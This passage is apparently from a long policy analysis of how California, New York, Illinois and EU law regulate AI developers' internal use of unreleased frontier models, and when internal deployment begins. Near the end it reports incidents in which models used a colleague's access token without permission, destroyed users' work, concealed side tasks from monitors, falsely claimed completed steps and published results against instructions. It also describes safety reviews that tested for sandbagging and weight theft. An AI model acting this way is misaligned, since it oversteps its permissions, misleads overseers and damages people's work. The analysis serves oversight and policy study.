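"Internal use" could be read to cover all use short of deployment, including evaluators' access. The framework clause pairs the decision to deploy a model with the decision to use it extensively inside the company, as if those were the only ways a model could enter service. It would also be odd for a law meant to provide information about models before release to leave out some of the people using them. But "internal" normally means inside the organisation, and the legislature removed evaluators' access from deployment without adding it to internal use. A developer that wanted to report less could reasonably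 rely on that ordinary meaning.

Several requirements narrow the gap. Employees were presumably using the same models that METR examined, so a developer would have to cover those models in its summaries anyway. The framework's general provisions on dangerous capabilities and safeguards apply to all of a large developer's frontier models, and developers must report incidents regardless of who was using the model.

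The risk created by an outsider's access can go unreported. Suppose a developer gives a helpful-only model to a testing firm, and a thief could reach it through the firm's poorly protected accounts. The developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because it hasn't deployed the model. Under the narrow reading of "internal use", it can also leave this risk out of its summaries to the state. The omission hardly matters with one careful tester, but it matters more if hundreds of outsiders have access for months and the developer classes them all as evaluators.

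Deleting the exclusion would be a poor remedy. If giving a model to testers counted as deployment, a large developer would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments, including outside evaluators' role in them, before those evaluators had started. A simpler fix would be to require that the summaries also cover risks from third-party access that isn't deployment.

### Why the public doesn't see the assessments

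An earlier version of SB 53 would have made more information about internal models public. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists how the bill had narrowed since the committee first approved it. One change removed risk assessments for models "that developers use for internal purposes" from the public disclosure requirements. Developers would instead send summaries confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services.

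The committee said all the changes on the list addressed "opposition concerns". The changes also dropped the requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three more business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic supported it. The analysis doesn't connect the change on internal models to any one of these groups, so it's unclear who asked for it.

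The change gave the state a new source of information but took one away from the public. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) collects successive summaries of the bill, in which the confidential submissions first appear in the same rewrite that turned the earlier "safety and security protocol" into the frontier AI framework. The committee considered these submissions especially important because the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, while transparency reports cover only released models. It quoted the expert working group that Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. The group had said that policies on internal deployment are common for other high-risk technologies.

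The act's own justification is that publishing the assessments could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That may well be true of some details, such as how a company monitors its agents. But California's constitution requires the legislature to make such a finding whenever it restricts access to official records, so the finding is weak evidence of why the change happened. It also doesn't explain why publishing redacted assessments would be unsafe, when the act allows redactions in everything else developers publish.

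The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents, but the act doesn't require it to publish even anonymised information about the summaries. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could publish redacted versions themselves, since they have to write the summaries anyway.

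### New York's two definitions

New York first defined "deploy" much more broadly. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), usually called the RAISE Act, defined it as either "to use a frontier model" or to make one foreseeably available to third parties. A developer whose staff used a model for ordinary work was therefore deploying it.

Exceptions covered training or developing the model, evaluating that model "or other frontier models", and complying with the law. Using a new model to repair the company's payroll software would therefore have counted as deployment, while running benchmarks on it would not. A developer could also have used one model to evaluate another without deploying the first, but using it to train another would have counted as deployment, because the exception for training mentioned only the model itself.

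Before deploying a model, a large developer would have had to put safeguards in place, publish a redacted safety protocol and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It could not have deployed the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. This prohibition would have applied to use by staff. SB 53 has no such prohibition for use by either staff or customers.

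Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. The amending bill, S 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), replaced the whole article and adopted California's definition of "deploy", including the exclusion for developing or evaluating the model, so a company's own use of a model no longer counts as deployment. The bill also removed the prohibition on unreasonable risk. It cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Enforcement begins in January 2027.

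The amendments also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. The first version covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if the episode provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face break-in could plausibly have qualified under that version. The amended act uses California's four categories instead.

In exchange, New York gained the regular summaries on internal use that its first version lacked. On several points the amended act is stricter than California's:

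- A developer that wants a schedule other than every three months needs the agreement of the state office that receives the summaries, a new body within the Department of Financial Services. In California it only has to give notice.
- The New York office may pass the summaries to other government bodies. SB 53 expressly allows officials to pass on incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but doesn't mention the summaries.
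- The deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours instead of 15 days.
- The office's yearly public report, which starts in 2028, may include any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety. That could include general findings about internal use.

New York also has one requirement that doesn't depend on deployment. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even in part, without filing a disclosure statement about its identity, offices and owners. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The law doesn't define "operate", but the word presumably means something different from "deploy", since both are listed. A company running an unreleased model for its own engineers in Manhattan would seem to be operating it.

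The New York act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes it more narrowly, as applying to developers that "make their models available in New York". A developer relying on this description could wrongly conclude that a model with no customers in New York was exempt.

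### Illinois and the federal bill

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Act as modelled in significant part on the other two laws.

The bill's engrossed text, which the Illinois General Assembly prepared after the first chamber passed the bill, defined "deploy" as California does but added "researching" to the exclusion. Access for the primary purpose of "researching, developing, or evaluating" the model was not deployment. A university group studying how a model represents language, without judging its safety or performance, would easily fit this exclusion. In California, the group would have to argue that its research was a form of evaluation. The added word would not help a drug company using the model to research new medicines,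 because the company would be researching medicines and not the model.

Illinois also requires a large developer's framework to address the risks of using frontier models internally, while transparency reports are due before deployment, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit obligations start a year later.

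Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, a requirement that California's legislators considered and dropped. The audits may matter most for internal models. If auditors check whether a company follows its whole framework, they will have to look at how it handles models that no customer has seen. Someone outside both the company and the government would then have a regular reason to examine internal use.

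| Law | Is staff use deployment? | Which purposes don't count as deployment? | Some duties that cover internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Developing or evaluating the model | Framework; confidential summaries on a schedule the developer can set |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | Yes | Training or developing the model; evaluating it or other frontier models; legal compliance | Published safety protocol; safeguards; prohibition on unreasonable risk |
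| New York, RAISE Act as amended | No | Developing or evaluating the model | Framework; confidential summaries on a schedule the office must accept; disclosure statement |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No, in the engrossed text | Researching, developing or evaluating the model, in the engrossed text | Framework, from January 2028 |

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying advanced systems unless they took part. It defines deployment as releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so use by employees would not count. Outside testing is harder to classify, because a tester who works through the developer's servers gets access to a system that has arguably never left the developer's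 custody.

### Applying the internal-use provisions

Developers have a lot of freedom over what to put in their summaries, so Delaney and colleagues wrote a guide with one reporting standard meant to satisfy the requirements of California and New York and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Their standard goes beyond the legal minimum, and they don't present the guide as legal advice.

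They avoid the problem of "extensively" by basing the test on how risky a system is instead of how much people use it. A system needs a report if it is riskier than anything the developer has released to the public. It might be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained with a new method that makes its goals harder to check. A helpful-only model would need a report even if only three people used it.

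The developer then has to check whether its safety case still holds. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. If a new model makes part of that argument outdated, Delaney and colleagues want an updated version within 14 days. They also want quarterly reports to catch small changes that add up. On that timetable, the state could have learned about a model like Mythos Preview about a month before its announcement.

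They also recommend splitting the report in two. Material on the behaviour of AI systems can go into a public summary, while details of how the company guards against its own employees belong in a confidential annex, since a malicious insider could exploit them. This protects sensitive information more precisely than California's blanket confidentiality, but it is voluntary, and a company can comply with SB 53 without publishing such a summary.

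*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, examines how California should implement SB 53, under which companies design their own safety measures and the government checks their claims. The study names several choices the state faces early on, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through information about incidents. It also warns that California will need to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. Much of that automation would presumably happen through internal use, so a framework that covers internal use in two vague sentences would do little to help officials anticipate it. Michael Chen, one of the study's writers, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries.

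The act gives California's agencies limited power to clarify its terms. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list does not include "deploy" or internal use. SB 53 authorises the Office of Emergency Services to adopt regulations only on federal standards that could substitute for the state's rules on incident reports. Earlier drafts let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but the legislature removed that power.

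New York's office has more discretion. It can adopt any rules it needs to implement the RAISE Act and may consider additional reporting requirements. For instance, it could specify when internal use becomes extensive, or require developers to include outside evaluators' access in their summaries. Developers that operate in both states might then find it easiest to follow New York's rule everywhere, even though California's courts would not have to accept it.

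## Whether the EU AI Act covers models used only by their developer

California's law explicitly regulates a developer's "internal use" of its models. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has no article that clearly includes or excludes such use, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a model that only the developer's staff use. The text makes most sense if the Act treats AI systems and models differently. On this reading, the Act probably applies to an internal AI system when employees in the EU work with it. It applies to the general-purpose model inside that system only if the employees' work with it is essential to something the company offers to outsiders, or affects people's rights.

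The distinction matters because the Act's rules on severe risk apply to models. A general-purpose AI model is, roughly, one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. If its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and protect it against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

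The Act's requirements for an AI system depend on the system's purpose. They are strictest for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and few apply to a tool that writes code. A developer could therefore accept that the Act covers its internal coding tool and still have little to do, as long as the Act's separate rules for models don't apply to the underlying model.

### What the Act means by "deployer"

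In the AI industry, deploying a model means making it available to people, but under Article 3(4) of the Act, a "deployer" is any person or organisation *using* an AI system under its authority. A bank that sifts job applications with another company's software is a deployer. A developer is also a deployer if its engineers use its own coding tool, but selling that tool to the bank only makes the developer a "provider", the Act's term for a company that develops a system or model and brings it to market, or puts a system into service, under its own name.

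Asking whether internal deployment is "deployment" therefore won't show which of the Act's duties apply. Three other terms matter more:

- *Making available on the market* (Article 3(10)) is supplying a system or a general-purpose model, paid or free, so that somebody can distribute or use it on the Union market. The supply has to happen "in the course of a commercial activity".
- *Placing on the market* (Article 3(9)) is doing this for the first time with a given system or model.
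- *Putting into service* (Article 3(11)) is supplying an AI system for first use, either directly to a deployer or "for own use in the Union", for its intended purpose.

Under the Act, only a system can be put into service. Article 2(1)(a), which sets out whom the Act applies to, lists providers who place systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. A developer could therefore argue that it has put a system into service for its staff without placing any model on the market.

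Two more clauses extend the Act's reach over systems, but neither mentions models. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers established or located in the Union, and Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers elsewhere if people in the Union use the system's output.

### The argument for covering internal models

Pistillo has made the fullest case that the Act reaches internal use, first in a memorandum that his organisation summarised in Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), and then in the version of May 2026. Pistillo calls the question open in both. His main argument about general-purpose models goes like this:

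1. A developer that makes a system available to its own staff in the EU puts that system into service.
2. Frontier models used inside a company normally run as part of such a system.
3. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service.
4. The Act's rules for models therefore apply, even if no customer ever gets the model.

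The claim that staff use can put a system into service is the strongest part of the argument, because the definition of putting into service contains the words "own use". Those words would have no effect if a company couldn't "supply" a system to itself, as a developer might argue. The Act's definition of an AI system also doesn't depend on whether the users are employees or customers. A developer might also point to the "intended purpose" requirement. Article 3(12) defines that purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, and an internal tool may have none of these. Pistillo answers that if the provider intended internal use, then internal use is the purpose. That seems right, since otherwise a company could escape the Act by not writing these documents.

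The more serious limit is geographical, because a system that only staff in San Francisco can use isn't for own use *in the Union*. Pistillo notes, however, that it is unclear how courts will interpret the phrase.

The factual claim that internal models run inside systems is hard to dispute. Pistillo gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built around its Gemini models and used to improve Google's data centres, chip design and AI training. The main exception is a model that nobody runs, which the argument does not cover.

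The step from system to model is weaker because it depends on Recital 97. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. The Court of Justice of the EU has held that a recital can help explain a legal rule but cannot override one. Pistillo relies on this limit himself when he refuses to let a different recital widen one of the Act's research exceptions. A developer could argue that, by the same limit, Recital 97 cannot make internal use count as supply on a market. Articles 3(9) and 3(10) require supply on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, and giving a tool to one's own employees is not supply on a market in any ordinary sense.

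Pistillo has a reply that doesn't rely on the recital. The EU's deforestation regulation defines "in the course of a commercial activity" to include use in a trader's own business. If the phrase has the same meaning in the AI Act, giving staff a new model could itself amount to placing it on the market. The definition makes sense for timber, because a company that burns imported wood in its own furnaces harms the forest as much as one that resells it. It fits the AI Act less well because, as Pistillo acknowledges, it would leave very little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. He also notes that Article 3(11) refers to use in the Union, while Article 3(10) refers to use on the Union *market*.

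He also argues that excluding internal general-purpose models would be strange, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones. This follows only if excluding the model also excludes the whole system. On the narrower reading, the system stays under the Act and only the model's extra duties are removed. That is still odd for a law concerned with systemic risk, but much less odd than the result he describes.

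### The exclusion for purely internal processes

Recital 97 also limits the argument considerably, in a sentence Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. The obligations for models "should in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect the rights of natural persons.

The words "in any case" suggest that this exclusion applies even when the developer has built the model into a system and put it into service. Anyone who relies on Recital 97 to bring a model into the Act has to accept this part of the recital too. A developer that persuaded a court to ignore the recital would lose the exclusion but would hardly need it, because the ordinary meaning of Articles 3(9) and 3(10) already favours the developer.

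In July 2025, the European Commission published its own interpretation in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, which lists nine examples of placing a model on the market. Eight are forms of supply to outsiders, such as a paid interface, a download or a mobile app. The ninth is use of a model for internal processes that either are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties" or "affect the rights of natural persons in the Union". The Commission's FAQ repeats both alternatives. Pistillo quotes the ninth example without these alternatives, as a model being "used for internal processes", which makes it look as though any internal use would be enough.

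The guidelines and the recital set the same test. Under the guidelines, a model is covered if its use is essential to an outside product or affects anyone's rights, and the recital exempts a model when neither condition holds.

But the Commission also goes further than the recital. It treats essential internal use as placing a model on the market, whether or not the developer has put a system into service. The recital's exclusion only describes when duties don't apply, and it doesn't follow that every other internal use places a model on the market. If the Commission is right, most of the steps in Pistillo's argument are unnecessary. However, the Commission's position is further from the wording of Article 3(9), so a developer would have more grounds to challenge it in court.

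The guidelines aren't binding, and they call for each case to be assessed individually. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A developer deciding this year whether to comply therefore has to take them seriously, even though a court could later interpret the Act differently.

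Neither text defines "essential". On a strict reading, a process is essential only if the company couldn't provide the product without it. On a looser reading, a process is essential if the product depends on it in practice. Under both readings, using a model to filter dangerous requests to a public chatbot is essential if the company wouldn't run the chatbot unfiltered, while using one to summarise staff meetings is not. The readings differ on research and programming, the most important internal uses at a frontier developer.

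### The research exceptions

Three provisions protect research. They overlap, but a developer would use each of them to make a different argument.

| Provision | What it takes out of the Act | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(63) | Models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market | Recital 97 restricts it to models with that "sole purpose" |
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models developed and put into service only for scientific research and development | Both the training and the use must have this one purpose |
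| Article 2(8) | Research, testing or development *on* a system or model | It ends when the system or model is placed on the market or put into service |

The exclusion is part of Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose AI model. A company that uses an unreleased model only to help design its next one can therefore argue that the model isn't yet a general-purpose AI model under the Act, so Recital 97's rule about providers of such models doesn't apply. Supporters of Pistillo's reading can answer that the company placed the model on the market when it built it into a system for its staff, which ended the exclusion. Both arguments are circular, because each assumes its own answer to the disputed question of whether the model has been placed on the market.

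The phrase "sole purpose" in Recital 97 means that the exclusion doesn't cover a research model that also drafts contracts for the company's legal department. The word "prototyping" may also narrow the exclusion, because it suggests work on an unfinished model rather than the use of a finished one for something else. But whether the exclusion covers a model that a company uses strictly for AI research remains in dispute, and that is the internal use that Pistillo finds potentially concerning.

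Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of ...". Pistillo argues that this exemption is narrow, even for a company that uses AI to do research, mainly because of the words "specifically" and "sole". A general-purpose model that the company trained with customers in mind wasn't specifically developed for science, however the research team uses it. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, and the Act applies to systems for product-oriented research once they are in service.

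The Act defines neither kind, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, known as REACH. There, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes trials in a pilot plant or at full production scale. He draws two criteria from this, the scale of the research and its purpose, and applies them to AI:

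- On the scientific side he puts "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour, and work on reverse-engineering a model's internal computations. OpenAI, for instance, trained models resembling its outdated GPT-2 with most of their weights forced to zero, so that researchers could follow what the rest were doing.
- On the product side he puts better use of graphics chips, and training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems.

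The examples are sensible, but the criterion of scale, borrowed from chemistry, doesn't work for AI. Pistillo himself points out that the Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale. EU data protection law, another possible source for a definition, describes scientific research as including technological development, applied research and privately funded research, with no limit on scale. If the Court of Justice adopted that description, much of an AI company's internal work could qualify as scientific. Purpose is a better criterion, but it's also blurry, because a finding about how today's models work may be used to train next year's product. The words "sole" and "specifically developed" narrow the exception more than any comparison with chemicals does.

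Article 2(6) leaves another gap because it refers to "AI systems *or* AI models". A company could build a research-only system around a general-purpose model and claim the exception for the system. Pistillo thinks the wording might exempt whichever of the two was purpose-built. The general-purpose model would then still be subject to the rest of the Act, but it would be harder to argue that putting an exempt system into service had placed the model on the market.

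**Article 2(8)** exempts work on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo argues that the Act can still cover internal use, because giving a system to staff puts it into service and so ends the exemption. He leaves open which earlier activities, such as planning, pre-training and post-training, are exempt. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a developer can't necessarily keep it by calling its engineers' daily work with a new model a test.

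The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a page of questions and answers, describes this exception more broadly than the article does. It says the exception covers research, development and prototyping that take place before a system or model is "released on the market", and does not mention putting into service. Read literally, this would exempt development work on a model until its public release, even if staff relied on it heavily. But the page is a simplified summary, and the article names both events.

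The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, didn't change the wording of either exception in Article 2.

### A coding assistant in Dublin and a model in California

Imagine an American developer with an unreleased model. In one version of the example, its engineers in Dublin use the model as a coding assistant. In another, only staff in California can log in, but they send some of what it produces to colleagues in Dublin. The likely results depend on what the staff do with it:

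| Who uses the model, and for what | Does the Act cover the system? | Do the rules for models apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers in Dublin, to maintain the company's public chatbot | Yes | Probably, unless "essential" has its strict meaning |
| Office staff in Dublin, to tidy up meeting notes | Yes | No |
| Recruiters in Dublin, to rank job applicants | Yes, as a high-risk use | Yes |
| Staff in California, who send reports to Dublin | Probably, because of the output | Probably not |
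| Staff in California, who send nothing to the EU | Probably not | Probably not |

*In Dublin*, the Act clearly covers the system, because the company has put it into service by making it available for its own use in the Union. The rule for deployers also covers it, because the engineers use it under the company's authority and are located in the Union. No research exception applies, because maintaining a commercial chatbot is neither scientific research nor work on the assistant itself.

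The model's status depends on whether the engineers' work with it is essential to the chatbot. The company could argue that people maintained software for decades without AI and could do so again, but this argument weakens as staff come to depend on the model. A company that believed its model produced a gain like the twelvefold increase in productivity that Anthropic's employees reported to METR would have trouble explaining why the model was not essential to its products.

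In the recruiters' case, ranking applicants plainly affects people's rights, so the model would be covered even if it had nothing to do with any product, and there is no need to settle what counts as essential. A company could also easily lose the exclusion by accident. If the developer gives every employee in Dublin general access to the assistant, it would lose the exclusion as soon as one manager used the assistant to decide whom to dismiss.

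If the company runs the system in California, it hasn't put it into service in the Union. Article 2(1)(c) may still cover the system because staff in Dublin use its output, and Recital 12 describes outputs as including content, predictions, recommendations and decisions. Pistillo gives a nearly identical example, in which a foreign developer runs an AI research system abroad and shares the results with its European staff.

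However, Article 2(1)(c) covers systems and does not trigger the obligations for models. Recital 97 ties the model to a system that the provider has put into service, and under Article 3(11) own use counts as putting into service only if it is in the Union. The Commission's example of essential internal processes doesn't specify where the processes must take place, so its wording fits the model in California if it writes code for a chatbot that Europeans use. But the guidelines also require that the example be read in line with Article 3(9), and a model that never leaves California has not obviously become available on the Union market.

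A developer could thus avoid most of the Act's rules on severe risk by denying its European staff access to the model and emailing them the results. If the model sabotaged the company's code or helped someone steal its weights, the harm could reach Europe just as easily as if staff there had been using the model.

### Duties over the whole life of a model

Whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company is a separate question from what it requires of a developer that will eventually sell its model in the EU. If the model will be sold there, its internal use matters even if every argument about Recital 97 fails.

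Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Under the guidelines, the provider must do so continuously throughout the model's life cycle, which the European Commission counts from the start of the large pre-training run. If these rules had applied to GPT-4, they would have covered its training and the six months it then spent inside OpenAI.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary set of measures that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Pistillo quotes it as allowing signatories to proceed with a model's development, marketing or *use* only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. The Code defines "use" to include the signatory's own use, and asks signatories to report how they have used the model, including to develop other models. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the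 Commission another adequate way of complying.

This duty can be reconciled with Article 2(8), which excludes development before market placement from the Act, if it falls on the provider of a marketed model and also covers the period before that model was marketed. In practice, a developer that hopes to sell a model must act from the start of training as though the duty applies, because it can't later go back and assess risks it ignored.

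The duty to notify the Commission clearly can arise before a model is trained. A provider has two weeks to notify it after learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold, and the guidelines expect developers to estimate the total before pre-training begins, since they plan their computing budgets in advance. However, the Commission's FAQ describes this duty as concerning models "to be placed on the EU market", so a developer that plans to keep a model to itself could argue that the duty doesn't apply.

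The Commission's broad definition of a single model extends these duties further. Under the guidelines, everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run is part of the same model's life cycle, before or after release. If a company sells a chatbot and its researchers use a helpful-only version trained from the same base, the two count as one model, so the risk assessment has to cover the researchers' version even though no customer can use it. This is a better result than most research definitions of internal deployment give, because they depend on whether the staff's version is a separate system.

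The Act's coverage is less clear if a company keeps a large model internal and sells a smaller one distilled from it, as one researcher in the 2026 interview study predicted. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, so they define "model" broadly. If the small model counts as a later stage of the large one, selling it would bring the large one under the Act. But the small model might have had its own pre-training run, and the guidelines don't address that case.

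Whether the Act covers internal use in its own right therefore matters most for models that their developers never sell in the EU. One example is Anthropic's unreleased model from 2022. A more troubling example would be a model that its developer tests, judges too dangerous to sell and keeps for its own research. If the internal-process exclusion applied, the developer would have fewer duties for that model than for a safer one it had put on sale.

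### Andrš and Huijts

Lawyers and commentators returned to the question after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published on the legal affairs site Lawfare, Eliška Andrš (2026) argues that the Act may apply to models that companies never release. She starts from OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. She also links the question to AI systems that build their own successors, since this often happens through internal deployment.

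Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, takes the opposite view in an article for The Platform Law Blog, also from September 2026. As PYMNTS summarises it, the Act's rules for general-purpose models generally don't cover internal research models or testing before a model is placed on the market, so incidents in controlled test environments may not be covered. He finds a similar weakness in the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms and search engines to limit certain systemic risks but does little about an internal AI model that isn't part of the regulated service.

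Huijts's position on testing is well supported. If a developer has only ever run a model in tests and never sells it, the developer has a good argument under Article 2(8) against almost any duty in the Act. But the term "internal research model" may also cover a model that hundreds of engineers use every day to build commercial products. Article 2(6) is too narrow to exempt that model, and Article 2(8) stops exempting it once the company gives it to staff in the EU for ordinary work.

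Andrš makes the more cautious claim, that the Act *may* apply, and both the Commission's guidelines and Recital 97 support it. Whether the Act covered the model in the July incident would depend on how and where OpenAI's staff used it. If they used it only in experiments, or only outside Europe, Huijts is probably right. If engineers in the EU also relied on it to run or improve ChatGPT, the Commission could treat it as a model on the Union market, and OpenAI would have had to report a serious incident to the AI Office. If OpenAI later sold the model in the EU, the life cycle that OpenAI had to manage would include the July tests.

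## When training and testing end and internal deployment begins

A developer that must assess a model before its staff use it needs to know when that use begins. The EU's research exceptions raise the same problem because they end once a provider puts a system into service. Internal deployment could begin when training ends, when someone outside the training team first queries the model, when an employee first uses its output in real work, or when managers formally approve it for internal use. These events can be weeks apart, and they don't always happen in that order.

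### Four possible starting points

The main argument for saying that internal deployment begins when training ends is that the weights have stopped changing by then, so the developer can test exactly the model that people will use. Meta's framework also places deployment after training.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a clear counterexample to the view that deployment starts when training ends. Staff worked with snapshots of it during late-stage training, and that view would count all of this use as development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that employees used the snapshots widely in Claude Code, mostly for ordinary engineering. They also submitted hundreds of observations, some of which described real damage. In one case, the model destroyed a user's existing changes to a code repository. In another, it needed a login to submit code, found an access token that it had recognized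 as another employee's, and used it without asking.

Anthropic also tested for dangerous capabilities before the weights were final. It tested many snapshots, including helpful-only ones, and counted the highest score any of them achieved.

A company could instead date internal deployment from the first query by someone outside the training team, since the model has then reached people who didn't build it. That query should be easy to find in the company's access logs. But safety testers may also be outside the training team. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security tested the model for 24 hours before the company opened it to staff more widely. Under this rule, their first query would have started the deployment, even though their testing was meant to come before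 it. The rule also misses cases where the training team uses a snapshot of its own model for work such as repairing the training code.

The first use of an output in real work is closer to the ordinary meaning of "deployed", because a company has deployed a tool once it relies on what the tool produces. With a chatbot, this might happen when an employee copies an answer into a document. An agent can affect the company's systems before anyone has looked at its output. Anthropic described a case in which Opus 4.6 treated a process it had launched as broken and shut down everything the user was running on that system. If that had been the model's first task, it would have done the damage before its deployment began under this definition.

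Formal approval gives a regulator a date and a person responsible. Anthropic's research leadership reviewed the test results for Mythos Preview before staff could use it in agentic tools. But Anthropic introduced that step for Mythos. With earlier models, staff could use a snapshot as soon as evaluations during training suggested it was ready. If only a dedicated review counts as formal approval, Opus 4.6 was never internally deployed before its release, even though employees used it widely. A law that relied on formal approval would therefore give companies a reason not to have an approval process.

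A company can also approve the same model twice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave staff limited access to a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI paused access after the model failed in ways that earlier evaluations had not revealed. In one such failure, according to Transformer, the model published benchmark results on GitHub against instructions. Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at OpenAI, later wrote that the company had improved its safeguards and redeployed the model. A rule that covered only the first approval would not require a new check before the second.

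### The first weeks of Claude Mythos Preview

During training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview would be very capable, and it wanted some assurance that the model wouldn't damage the company's own infrastructure. It therefore kept the first deployable version out of agentic tools such as Claude Code and restricted it to a small testing group. In the 24-hour review, the specialists ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. Among other things, they:

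- ran automated audits of the model's behaviour, including one in which they suppressed its awareness of being in a test
- checked whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities
- replayed a week of real prompts that staff had given to coding agents
- tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and the model refused to steal the weights or keys even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes falsely claimed to have carried out steps. The team recommended going ahead, and Anthropic made this early version available for internal use on 24 February 2026.

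The company announced the model on 7 April, exactly six weeks after wider internal access began on 24 February. According to the guide *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, the model was available internally for "at least six weeks". "At least" is the safer wording because the testing group had the model before 24 February. A 24-hour review that finished in time for the wider access must have begun by 23 February.

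The four starting points give these dates for Mythos Preview:

| Starting point | Date |
|---|---|
| First query from outside the training team | 23 February or earlier, assuming some reviewers were outside that team |
| Formal approval | By 24 February |
| First output used in real work | Probably 24 February or soon after |
| End of training | Between 24 February and 7 April |

Training ended last because Anthropic was still changing the model while its employees used it. They saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions, and Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response.

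The 24-hour review had missed the most worrying of these behaviours. Anthropic later wrote that it had not known the level of risk when it first chose to deploy the early versions internally. The automated auditor struggled to imitate very long working sessions, and many of the worst behaviours were too rare to see without a large number of transcripts. The short deadline also encouraged testers to look for the most blatant failures.

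Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models and improve it with rehearsals and more realistic tests. But one problem it identified will be hard to remove. Giving a model to only a few people limits the damage it can do during a test, but those people can't reproduce the variety of work that the whole staff will give it. The company will therefore always learn something from internal use that it couldn't learn beforehand. According to the same risk-reporting guide, companies even deploy models internally in order to spend weeks or months testing their safety.

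Internal deployment therefore has to start when the company begins to use the model for something besides testing, rather than when testing ends.

### The purpose test and the exposure test

Evaluators give a model work to do, but they don't want the product of that work. For example, Anthropic staff first gave a set of coding prompts to an agent because they wanted the code, so that use was deployment. Reviewers later gave the same prompts to Mythos Preview to find out how it would behave, which was not deployment.

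This suggests a *purpose test*: does the company want the output for itself, or only for what the output reveals about the model?

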